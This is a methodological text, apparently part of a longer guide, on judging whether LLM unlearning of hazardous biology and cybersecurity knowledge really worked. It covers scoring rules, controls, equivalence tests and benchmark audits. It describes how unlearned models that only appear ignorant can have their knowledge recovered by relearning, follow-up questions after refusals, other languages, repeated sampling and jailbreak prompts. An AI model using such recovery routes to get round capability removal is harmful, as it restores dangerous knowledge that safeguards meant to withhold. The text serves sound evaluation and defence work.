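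| O2 | .32 | **.60** | .46 | (.86) | | |
| H3 | **.83** | .51 | **.60** | .30 | (.84) | |
| O3 | .53 | **.78** | .28 | **.56** | .49 | (.82) |

The validity values, in bold, run from .56 to .83, which meets the first criterion. Each is also higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method, as the second requires. For the third, H1's validity values of .64 and .83 both exceed its correlation of .55 with O1, and the other five tests pass in the same way. The fourth criterion concerns the pattern of relations among traits. Two traits have only one relation, so applying this criterion would require a third trait.

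The correlation between H1 and H3 is the highest in the table, at .83, because methods 1 and 3 both score option letters. Even different traits correlate at .51 and .53 across these two methods, compared with .30 and .32 across methods 1 and 2. Relative to those baselines, H1 and H3 agree by about .31 more than different traits do, and H1 and H2 by about .33, so the higher correlation is not stronger evidence.

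So far the matrix supports the tests. It does not yet support any claim about the model that the engineer wants to release. For that the engineer compares its scores, in percent correct, with those of the base model and of a similar model trained without the hazardous material:

| Test | Base model | Unlearned model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: letter, plain question | 72 | 27 | 26 |
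| H2: written, plain question | 58 | 24 | 6 |
| H3: letter, after further training | 74 | 51 | 31 |
| O1: letter, plain question | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| O2: written, plain question | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| O3: letter, after further training | 76 | 75 | 75 |

The removal claim is false, even though the tests passed every criterion that applied. The first row appears to support the claim. In the second row, however, the unlearned model writes four times as many correct answers as the never-trained one. In the third, the same extra training raises the never-trained model's score by 5 points and the unlearned model's by 24. Performance on ordinary biology is nearly unchanged throughout.

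An engineer could also fill the matrix with changes, subtracting each model's score after unlearning from its score before. This removes differences in how good the base models were, but it makes the scores less reliable, because subtraction cancels what the two scores share and keeps the noise in both. If the two scores have equal spread, a reliability of .90 each, and a correlation of .80, their difference has a reliability of only .50. A large drop is also not evidence of absence, since a model can lose 30 points and still retain half the material.

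### Choosing the pool of models

An investigator who studies only unlearned models will find weak correlations between tests, because the models hardly differ in the target knowledge. Suppose two tests correlate at .80 across a pool that runs from intact to fully unlearned models. In a subgroup whose spread on the first test is a quarter as large, the correlation falls to about .32, assuming a linear relation with the same scatter throughout. This effect, which psychometricians call restriction of range, does not mean that either test has got worse.

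Too much contrast between the models in a pool can inflate correlations. The statisticians Bland and Altman, whom *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* follows, pointed out that a high correlation between two measures of one property may reflect little more than a sample that varies widely. If half the models are intact and half have been through severe unlearning, any two abilities that unlearning damages will correlate, including knowledge of biology and the ability to write fluently about it. Including intermediate checkpoints helps, as does calculating the correlations within each group as well as across the whole pool.

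Models are also not independent cases, as unrelated people are. If 80 percent of the variance in scores lies between base models, sixty checkpoints made from six base models give about as much information about the average score as seven independent models would. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* allows for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole model families, recalculates the correlations, and takes the confidence interval from their spread.

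Samples are often small even before this adjustment. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a multitrait-multimethod matrix from 25 models. With 25 independent cases, a correlation of .50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from .13 to .75. In the invented matrix, the correlation of .64 between H1 and H2 has an interval from .41 to .79 if all 40 checkpoints count as independent, and a wider one if they don't. Differences of a few hundredths between entries in these matrices are too small to interpret.

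### Whether the test means the same after unlearning

A comparison of scores before and after unlearning assumes measurement invariance. *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Parenting Sense of Competence (PSoC)* explains the idea for people: respondents from different groups who have the same position on a trait should respond similarly. For unlearning, a base model and an unlearned model that know equally much should get about the same score. In a simple version, the expected score Y of a model in group g is

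$$Y = \tau_g + \lambda_g T$$

where T is the model's knowledge, the loading λ_g says how much the score rises with knowledge, and the intercept τ_g is the score of a model with none. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance:

- *Configural*: the same items measure the construct in each group.
- *Metric*: the loadings are also equal, so one more unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the score in each group.
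- *Scalar*: the intercepts are equal too, which is necessary for comparing average scores.

On a four-option test, a model that answers correctly when it knows the answer and guesses when it doesn't scores 25 + 0.75T, where T is the percentage of answers it knows. If unlearning makes the model choose the letter A for every question about hazardous biology, and the correct letters are evenly spread, it scores 25 whether T is 0 or 90. The loading has fallen from 0.75 to zero, so the test no longer measures knowledge, but the score is the same as after perfect removal. A milder fault, such as a tendency to rank the right option slightly lower, would show up as a lower intercept, and an investigator who assumed invariance would count it as lost knowledge.

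Psychometricians also look for differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability but from different groups perform differently on the same question. Detecting it requires matching the groups on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, calls such matching ill-defined for language models because the language itself affects their overall performance. It also found no systematic use of cross-lingual invariance tests on language-model benchmarks. Unlearning makes the matching problem worse because it is meant to change the ability on which the investigator would match.

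One partial check is to test the model, in the same format, on a subject the engineers didn't target, such as chemistry for the RMU model, though this can't rule out a failure that only hazardous text triggers. A more specific one is to put the answer in the question, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. If a model still picks the wrong letter, it has a problem with the test or with processing the text, so its low score is poor evidence about what its weights contain.

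### Non-significant differences and upper bounds

A non-significant difference between an unlearned model and a never-trained one does not establish that the knowledge is gone. It may mean that any difference is too small to matter, or that the data are too few or too noisy to detect one. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

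A standard measure in unlearning research can mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence of forgetting. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, defines Forget Quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Each question gets a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these ratios in the unlearned model and in a model that never saw the forget set. *TOFU* treats a high p-value as strong forgetting, although it means only that the test didn't find a difference.

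A p-value depends on the number of questions. With 40 questions, as in the benchmark's smallest forget set, the gap has to reach about .30 before the test gives p below .05. With 200 questions it has to reach about .14, and with 400 about .10. The same imperfect model could therefore pass on the small set and fail on the large one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes this criticism, describing Forget Quality as a measure of detectability, not magnitude. One rival method in its comparison passed with a p-value of .58 even though the model had collapsed and produced much more gibberish than under the paper's own method. In October, *Nullify* (2026) still reported p-values as forgetting scores, .96 with 200 questions and .58 with 400. The lower value could come from worse forgetting or just from the larger sample.

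Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first sets bounds within which a difference would be too small to matter, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference lies outside them. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against each bound. According to Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, an investigator who cares about only one direction needs only one of them. For a removal claim, that is the test against the upper bound:

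$$t_U = \frac{(M_u - M_n) - \Delta_U}{SE}$$

M_u is the unlearned model's score, M_n is the never-trained model's score, Δ_U is the smallest excess that would matter, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If t_U is far enough below zero, the investigator can reject an excess as large as Δ_U. Using too few questions makes SE large and the test harder to pass, so a weak study no longer favours the claim.

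An equivalent approach is to report an upper confidence bound. After RMU, Yi-34B answered 30.7 percent of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 32.8 percent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 32.8 percent corresponds to knowing about 10 percent of the answers, or about 130. Even a model that scored exactly 25 percent would have an upper bound of 27.0 percent, so the test could not rule out that it knew about 34 answers, or 3 percent. With only 100 questions, the same score could not rule out that it knew between 9 and 10 percent. Written answers allow tighter bounds because guessing rarely succeeds. If a model gets none of 300 questions right, the upper bound is about 1 percent.

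These bounds cover sampling error in the choice of questions but not suppression. They also concern an average, so the few facts a model still has could be the ones that matter most. There is no statistical rule for choosing Δ_U. Tomek and colleagues say the choice depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and ask researchers to state and defend it. Whoever sets Δ_U for a hazardous subject has to judge how much remaining knowledge would help a malicious user.

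A claim that other knowledge was retained also needs a bound, in this case on the acceptable loss. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearned models were equivalent to their baselines on retained material, allowing a difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons established equivalence. The average for similarity of plot in English fell from 0.98 to 0.79, well outside the bounds. The average for narrative voice in Dutch fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, but the samples were too small to establish equivalence.

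Equivalence tests are rare in this field. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applied one to image classifiers, with a margin of 5 percentage points, and notes that unlearning researchers typically judge by inspection whether results are "similar". Sample size is a serious obstacle when the cases are models. By Lakens's figures, ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80 percent power takes 70 cases in each group, and ruling out a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,713. Investigators will often have to put many questions to a few models and limit their conclusions to those models.

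### What to compare the model with

A score can be too low to show that a capability is absent. In a study of models that predict material properties, *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that gradient ascent raised the error on the data to be forgotten above that of a model retrained without them, and ended up further from the retrained model than gentler methods did. Similarly, a language model that scores well below chance on hazardous questions may be using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. An upper bound on the score would not catch this, so it helps to set a lower bound too.

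Exact resemblance is too strict a standard, though. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that a sensitive enough test will distinguish two models retrained from scratch with different settings, even though neither has seen the forgotten data. The paper proposes testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model than to the original. This is too lenient for a dangerous capability. If the base model scores 72 and the never-trained model 26, an unlearned model that scores 45 would pass while retaining much of the capability. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a definition that avoids both problems by requiring the average distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions to be no greater than a chosen ε, which has the same role as an equivalence bound.

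All these comparisons need a model that was never trained on the target material. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a developer who had such a model would not need to unlearn anything. Without one, or an otherwise similar model trained on filtered data, the investigator has to use the theoretical guessing rate as the baseline, which is too low if the questions contain clues.

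### Positive and negative controls in OpenUnlearning

A model never trained on the target knowledge serves as a negative control, and a model known to have that knowledge serves as a positive control. The test should find the knowledge only in the positive control. Dorna and colleagues used both controls to evaluate the measures themselves. They trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, 30 with the target knowledge and 30 without it. The target was 400 questions and answers about 20 of TOFU's invented authors.

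The positive models learned these facts in one of three forms: the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. Some of the negative models were trained only on the other authors. Others were also trained on the target questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities, so that a measure could not separate the two groups by the style of the material alone. Each kind of data was used with five learning rates and two stopping points, giving 30 models on each side.

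Dorna and colleagues then tested how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and .5 means none.

They also put about 400 unlearned models through two stress tests. In quantization, they stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no information about the forgotten material. In relearning, they trained the models on that material and compared their recovery with that of a model that had never been trained on it. For each measure, they kept only the models that the measure classed as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20 percent of their general usefulness. A stability score of 1 means that quantization brought back no apparent knowledge or, in the relearning test, that the unlearned models recovered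 no faster than the never-trained model.

| Measure | Separation (AUC) | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | .95 | .92 | .43 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | .93 | .48 | .57 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | .93 | .48 | .57 |
| Extraction Strength | .92 | .95 | .68 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | .92 | .56 | .59 |
| Exact Memorization | .90 | .92 | .59 |
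| ROUGE, paraphrased | .89 | .93 | .45 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | .83 | .85 | .45 |
| Probability | .82 | .60 | .70 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | .81 | .61 | .40 |
| ROUGE | .79 | .93 | .48 |
| Probability, paraphrased | .71 | .60 | .98 |

ROUGE measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. Its AUC of .79 means that when a model that had learned the facts was paired with one that hadn't, the one that hadn't scored higher about one time in five. A model can get a fair score by matching the parts of an answer that don't contain the fact. Truth Ratio had the highest AUC, .95. Membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data, separated the groups well in three of its four versions but was unstable when the researchers quantized the models. Extraction Strength, which measures how little of an answer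 the model needs to complete the rest, had the best overall balance.

A stable measure is not necessarily a good one. The paraphrased probability was almost perfectly stable under relearning but was the worst at detecting knowledge, and a measure that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable. Scoring also counts as part of the method, because the same kind of retraining led to very different verdicts depending on how the researchers scored the models afterwards, with values in the last column ranging from .40 to .98.

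The positive models used to calculate AUC had learned the facts, and nobody had tried to make them forget. A high AUC therefore shows that a measure detects unsuppressed knowledge, but the measure may still miss suppressed knowledge, which matters for removal claims. For example, Truth Ratio's relearning score of .43 means that many models classed as unlearned on this measure regained the facts much faster than the control.

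The setting is also far from hazardous biology. The model is small and learned facts about invented people in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a large model may have been trained on thousands of documents containing the same biological facts. Thirty models in each group is a small sample. The AUC for ROUGE would have a margin of error of about .12 if the models were independent, but they all come from the same base model, so the true margin may be larger. Dorna and colleagues say that their findings need testing on other tasks and unlearning methods.

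In October 2026, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the same approach to models that process images as well as text. It covered 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with about seven times as many parameters. The AUC ranged from .586 for a version of membership inference to .991 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares each model directly with a never-trained reference. Multiple-choice classification reached only .604. ROUGE did better than before, at .870, so a measure validated in one setting needs to be validated again in the next.

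One test in the same study lacked a working positive control. On a classification test about the target people, the model that had learned about them scored 27.35 percent and the never-trained model scored 40.41. A low score on that test can't be evidence of forgetting, because the model with the knowledge also scored low. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness score of the ten unlearning methods, .881, but it had reduced general usefulness to .066, so there was little left for any attack to recover.

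### Recoveries and nulls

A single sound recovery refutes a claim of absence, however many other tests found nothing. A recovery is sound only if it does not come from guessing, clues in the prompt or facts taught during the test, which evaluators can check by treating a negative control identically. In the invented example, the unlearned model scored 51 percent after further training and the control scored 31 percent. The 20-point difference is the evidence of remaining knowledge.

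A null result is good evidence of absence only if the test would probably have found the knowledge had it been there. Suppose a test detects knowledge in 95 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of those that don't. A null result then divides the odds that the model still has the knowledge by 19. If the test detects knowledge in only 30 percent of the models that have it, with the same false alarm rate, a null result divides the odds by less than 1.4, which is very weak evidence of absence.

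The detection rate has to come from positive controls that resemble the suspected case. For an unlearned model, the base model is too easy a control, because direct questions elicit the knowledge. A better control would be a model in which engineers have deliberately suppressed the knowledge and can restore it on demand. If a method finds nothing in that model, finding nothing in the unlearned model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

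## Multiple-choice and open-ended questions as two methods

An investigator can get a second method from WMDP by removing the answer options and asking the model to write its answer. The questions stay the same, so if both formats measure knowledge, their results should mostly match. But each format has several possible scoring rules, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

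### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

The standard rule compares the model's logits for the letters A to D at the first position of its answer. Models usually treat "A" and "a" as separate tokens, so the support for one option may be split between them. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, combined such variants when testing an unlearning method on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and found that this often changed the chosen answer. They describe adding logits, but their example adds probabilities, which is not equivalent. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so adding logits multiplies the probabilities, and a letter with one very unlikely variant can score low even if its other variant is likely.

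Another rule ignores the letters. The evaluator shows the question alone, calculates the probability of each answer's full text, and takes the highest. For an answer a made of n tokens, following a question q, this is

$$\log P(a\mid q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers lose to short ones unless the evaluator divides the sum by n. In this invented question, the correct answer is C:

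| Option | Capital letter | Capital or small letter | Length in tokens | Full answer | Full answer, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .20 | .21 | 2 | **.040** | .20 |
| B | **.26** | .27 | 4 | .008 | .30 |
| C (correct) | .24 | **.31** | 6 | .016 | **.50** |
| D | .18 | .19 | 5 | .001 | .25 |

The model fails if the evaluator counts only capital letters or uses the total probability of the answer, and passes under the other two rules. Such differences can be large over a whole test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report 53.9 percent under one scoring format and 26.3 percent under another. Full-answer scoring also doesn't suit every question, because some questions make sense only when the reader can see all the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used it for only 1,076 of the 1,273 biology questions, on which their filtered models scored at chance.

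Finally, the evaluator can let the model write a reply and search it for an answer letter. This is closest to how people use a model, but a reply with no letter counts as wrong. If a damaged model names a letter in 60 percent of its replies and guesses each time, it scores 15 percent. Under the standard rule, the same model would score about 25 percent, because the evaluator always takes one of the four letters, however improbable they all are. The total probability of the four letters is therefore worth reporting. If it is only 0.001 and the rest goes to nonsense, the ranking of the letters is poor evidence of what the model knows about biology.

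### Partial knowledge, scores below chance and broken formats

Knowledge is often partial, but the usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out one wrong option has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly instead of one in four. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 percent on WMDP biology. It may know about 8 percent of the answers and guess the rest, or it may rule out one wrong option on about three quarters of the questions. Scoring full answers without showing the options would help to separate these cases, because the model would have no options to eliminate.

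A score well below 25 percent can mean that the model's replies are unusable, or that training has specifically lowered the ranking of correct answers. The evaluator can tell these apart by checking where the model ranks the correct option. A model that lacks the information should rank it last in about a quarter of the questions. If a model ranks it last in 60 percent, it still has the information, and choosing its lowest-ranked option would give the correct answer 60 percent of the time.

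Unlearning can also break a model's ability to use the answer format, leaving a score near chance that looks like ignorance. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found this in models altered by gradient ascent and its variants, including negative preference optimization (NPO). When the team added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP biology questions, the altered models chose it very often, as if admitting ignorance. The models chose the fifth option about as often when the team replaced its wording with "I like the weather in California". When the team shuffled the positions of the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options.

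The models had been choosing the last answer option regardless of its content. They put almost all the probability for the first token on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. A near-chance WMDP score from such a model is weak evidence that it has lost any knowledge of biology.

RMU models had a milder form of the problem. When Gu and colleagues made minor changes to the prompt format, the rate at which the RMU model chose "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 12.13, compared with 1.12 for the base model. Investigators should therefore test an unlearned model with several versions of the prompt, even if the base model's results barely differed between them.

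### Audits of the WMDP questions

Models can answer some WMDP questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues set aside 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, almost a third, because models could exploit shortcuts such as picking the longest option. A model that used shortcuts to get all 405 right and guessed on the rest would score about 49 percent while knowing no biology. If unlearning then made it worse at comparing options, its score would fall towards 25 percent, and an evaluator could easily mistake the drop for forgetting.

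The problem is worse in multiple-choice versions of TOFU. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B answered more than 63 percent of the questions correctly without any training on the invented authors. The example they print has six options, so random guessing would score about 17 percent. The question is how an author uses her Chilean background, and only one option describes her doing so. The wrong options mention subjects such as Japanese gardens, and some contain words such as "incorrect" or "mistakenly". They removed the guessable questions before testing their method.

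Other WMDP questions do require knowledge, but of a harmless kind. Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions, and they judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One of these asked which command changes a file's permissions. An ideal unlearned model should still answer such questions, so it should score above chance. Gemma 2 9B got 58 percent on the whole test before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

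$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx 0.30$$

Easley and Farquhar think the true floor may be higher, because the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the floor would be 37 percent. Their own unlearned model also scored 37 percent, but they stopped training when accuracy fell below 38 percent, so the match is not independent evidence of precise removal.

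The estimate depends on one team's judgement and a small sample. With 20 of 128 questions judged harmless, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 23 percent, which puts the lower figure between about 28 and 33. Even so, the estimate changes how we should interpret the standard RMU results. Calculated the same way, the lower figure is 28.0 percent for Zephyr-7B, 28.9 for Yi-34B and 29.2 for Mixtral-8x7B. After RMU, these models scored 28.2, 29.0 and 30.8 on cybersecurity. These scores are about what precise removal would produce if the models were originally no better at the harmless questions than at the rest. If they originally answered nearly all the harmless questions correctly, scores this low mean that RMU also destroyed ordinary computing knowledge.

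The questions may also have little to do with the text used for unlearning. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) took words of at least seven characters from each correct answer and searched for them in WMDP's forget corpus. They found a match for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Most of these matches may be coincidences. They read five of the cybersecurity matches closely, and only one of the matched documents taught something relevant. In another match, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a text about graphics memory.

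Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus contains the answers to 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions. They inspected only five matches and found one to be genuine, which is too little evidence for such a narrow range, since the true rate among the matches could be almost zero or over two thirds. They did not inspect the biology matches. The search would also miss short technical terms and paraphrases. However, Easley and Farquhar independently found little useful text in the cybersecurity corpus, since many documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three meaningful sentences.

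This mismatch may explain why unlearning methods differ so much on the cybersecurity test. The method in *SHRED* targets the specific content of each document, and it lowered the score by only about 3 to 5 points. RMU disrupts how the model processes anything that resembles the forget set, including questions whose answers were never in the corpus. A large drop may therefore come from disrupting the model broadly across the field, and a small one from precisely removing text that mostly did not cover the test.

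### Scoring written answers

Written answers solve several of these problems. The model has no options to compare, guessing rarely succeeds, and the evaluator can see whether the model refuses or produces nonsense. But a person or program has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

**Text overlap.** The most common automatic score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the reply and the reference answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, show how this can fail on TOFU. They asked an NPO-unlearned model which language one of the invented authors usually writes in. The reference answer, a sentence of about fourteen words, said that she writes in English to reach a global audience. The model's reply, "She mainly writes in English," fully reveals the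 fact but scores only 0.20 because it shares just three words with the reference. Dividing by the length of the reply would have given 0.60. A model unlearned by gradient ascent answered another question by repeating "always" and scored 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the first failure to what they call the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to one, so when training makes one reply less likely, others must become more likely. The increase goes mostly to replies that were already likely, and many of these are paraphrases of the suppressed reply. Methods that penalise particular wordings may therefore lower the overlap score without removing the fact.

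Overlap scores can also be too high. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented personal profiles and then tried to make them forget some of the profiles. On English questions about the profiles to be forgotten, Llama 2 matched the reference answer exactly only 36 percent of the time, but its average overlap score was 0.87. All the answers follow fixed templates, so a model can probably give the wrong birthday or employer and still get almost all the other words right.

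Even a human reader may find it hard to classify a reply. Hu and colleagues asked several models for the birth date of a fictional author, born on 9 June 1951. The models unlearned by gradient ascent and RMU gave the correct date, another refused, and another produced repeated Cyrillic text. A model never trained on this author answered 12 August 1971. The model unlearned with NPO answered 17 April 1951, and the one unlearned with SHRED answered 25 March 1951. Hu and colleagues class both of these replies as invented, but both contain the right year. This is only one question and the match may be a coincidence, but scoring the whole date as right or wrong would miss what may be partial memory.

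**Model judges.** Many evaluators now use another language model to grade replies. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, and Li, Wang and colleagues have theirs rate how natural a reply is and how similar it is to the original, so that nonsense does not pass as successful forgetting. The grades depend heavily on the instructions. When Easley and Farquhar used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether replies to harmful requests complied, they gave it a separate category for nonsense, since a judge without one might class garbled text as harmful. The model also tended to give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 until they told it not to, and when it graded several replies together, one grade could affect another. They chose the cut-off for a harmful reply by comparing the model's grades with human ones. For hazardous biology, that comparison would require people who know the subject, because a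 model judge that lacks that knowledge can't reliably tell a correct technical answer from a fluent wrong one.

**Refusals.** Whether a refusal is evidence of ignorance depends on what happens next. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model trained to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions still did well on the same questions in multiple-choice form. They also asked each model a follow-up question after a refusal:

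| Model | Refused the first time (%) | Refused both times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then alignment to a refusal state | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR, then alignment to a refusal state | 64.31 | 63.00 |

BLUR is a method related to RMU, and the last two rows use the team's own technique, which steers the model's activations towards those it has when refusing. After ordinary refusal training, the model kept to its refusal in only about 41 percent of the cases where it had first refused. Its second reply in the other cases wasn't necessarily correct, because RMU had already lowered its multiple-choice score considerably and the model may have invented the answer. It is best to record a refusal as its own category and follow it with other tests.

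**Repeated sampling.** Evaluators often let the model generate one reply by taking the most likely token at each step. A model that gives the correct answer 5 percent of the time will then usually appear ignorant. If the evaluator draws k independent replies instead, each correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 5 percent, the chance of at least one correct reply is 64 percent for 20 replies and over 99 percent for 100. Lucky guesses also become more likely with more replies. A model that guesses correctly once in a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 replies, and ten random guesses on a four-option question include the right letter 94 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to draw the same number of replies from a never-trained model. It also matters whether a user could tell the correct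 reply from the wrong ones.

Hwang and colleagues invented 40 people, with seven facts about each, and wrote every question and answer in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Llama 2 and the more multilingual Qwen2 until both had almost perfectly memorised all five versions, then used only English text to make the models unlearn some of the people. Qwen2 scored 0.00 on the English questions about these people, but it was answering mostly in Chinese, and some of the replies suggested that it had retained the facts. A program that compares words with an English reference can't detect correct answers in Chinese. On the Chinese questions about the same people, Qwen2 still scored 0.64.

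Qwen2 also scored 0.00 on the English questions it was meant to keep answering, which was a warning sign. An evaluator who noticed this might have concluded that the model had collapsed, but that would also have been wrong, because it scored 0.86 in Chinese on the retained people. Llama 2 hardly ever switched language, so the effect may be limited to multilingual models that have learned the same facts in several languages. Large models have probably learned much of ordinary biology in several languages.

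### Twelve unlearning methods in both formats

Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods, grouped into three families, on WMDP biology with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity text as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. None of the earlier evaluations they list for these methods used open-ended questions to test removal on WMDP.

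For the written test, they removed the options and added a few example answers to the prompt to show the desired style. They then calculated an entailment score, using another model to check whether the content of each reply agreed with a reference answer, which was the base model's own reply. The score therefore measures agreement with the base model, including any mistakes it made, and a lower score means less remaining knowledge. They also tested general usefulness in both formats. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA, and the written tests were GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

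| Family and methods | Removal, multiple choice | Removal, written answers | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Generally strongest | Generally strongest | Falls sharply on written tasks |
| Representation misalignment: RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | RMU about equal to NPO | RMU clearly different from NPO | Best kept, though TAR loses much of its written ability |
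| Rejection-based: ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | Weakest | Varies widely between methods | DPO stays close to the base model on written tasks, IDK+AP does much worse |

The rejection-based methods change rank the most between the two removal tests. They do poorly on multiple choice, where a model can't refuse. Their results on written answers vary much more, and the best of them is DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. IDK+AP has the same aim but a stricter loss, and Fan and colleagues think this is why it damages general usefulness more. A refusal contains no biology, so a model that refuses can get a low entailment score even if it still has the knowledge.

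Divergence-driven methods ranked first on removal scores alone. But when Fan and colleagues averaged results across both formats and considered removal and usefulness together, representation misalignment came first, rejection-based methods second and divergence-driven methods last.

A smaller comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from a different developer, shows the reason:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
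|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | .36 | .32 |
| WMDP, written answers (lower is better) | .28 | .34 |
| MMLU | .72 | .76 |
| MathQA | .51 | .53 |
| GSM8K, written | .00 | .90 |
| IFEval, written | .14 | .45 |

RMU looks slightly better at removal on multiple-choice questions, and NPO looks slightly better on written answers. The two are also close on the multiple-choice tests of usefulness. But the NPO model solved none of the maths problems, so its lower score on written biology may only reflect a general loss of the ability to write answers. Its entailment score of 0.28 could mean that it still writes some correct biology, or that the score does not fall to zero even for useless text. Scoring a never-trained model in the same way would help to settle this.

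Other results from the same model suggest that NPO had left much of the knowledge in place. After Fan and colleagues trained the two models on unrelated tasks, such as maths problems and sentence classification, the NPO model's score on the target rose to between .53 and .70, depending on the task, and the RMU model's only to between .32 and .36. These tasks don't teach hazardous biology, so the NPO model must already have had much of that knowledge. Further training on samples of the forget set raised the scores to .69 for NPO and .79 for RMU, so the RMU model then scored higher.

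With Llama-3-8B, divergence-driven methods were also harder to get around with adversarial prompts than representation misalignment methods. Fan and colleagues think this may be because the models treated with divergence-driven methods had become worse at writing anything. Storing the weights at lower precision had little effect on the multiple-choice results, with NPO staying at .28 and RMU going from .27 to .26. Fan and colleagues used only automatic scores and suggest human grading as a check.

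### Why the formats agree for people

In tests of people, the two formats usually measure much the same thing. Michael Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* found 67 relevant studies, 29 of which reported a total of 56 correlations between the formats. After correction for unreliability, the correlations still varied a great deal, mainly because of how the test writers had built the questions. When both formats used the same questions, with and without options, the average correlation was close to 1. It was lower when the questions differed, especially when the written test consisted of essays. An investigator who removes only the options from WMDP is using the design in which people's scores agree best.

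Unlearning can remove the cause of that agreement. A student who learns a fact gets better at both recognising it and writing it down, and one who never learned it is usually bad at both, so differences in knowledge move the two scores together. Unlearning trains a model specifically to do badly on questions about one subject, which nobody has done to the students, and this training may affect one format more than the other. NPO lowers the probability of particular sentences and may leave paraphrases or the ranking of answer letters largely intact. Refusal training changes what the model writes, but a test that reads only the four answer letters may show little change. RMU responds to hazardous text in the prompt, and a multiple-choice question contains more of it because it includes the answer options.

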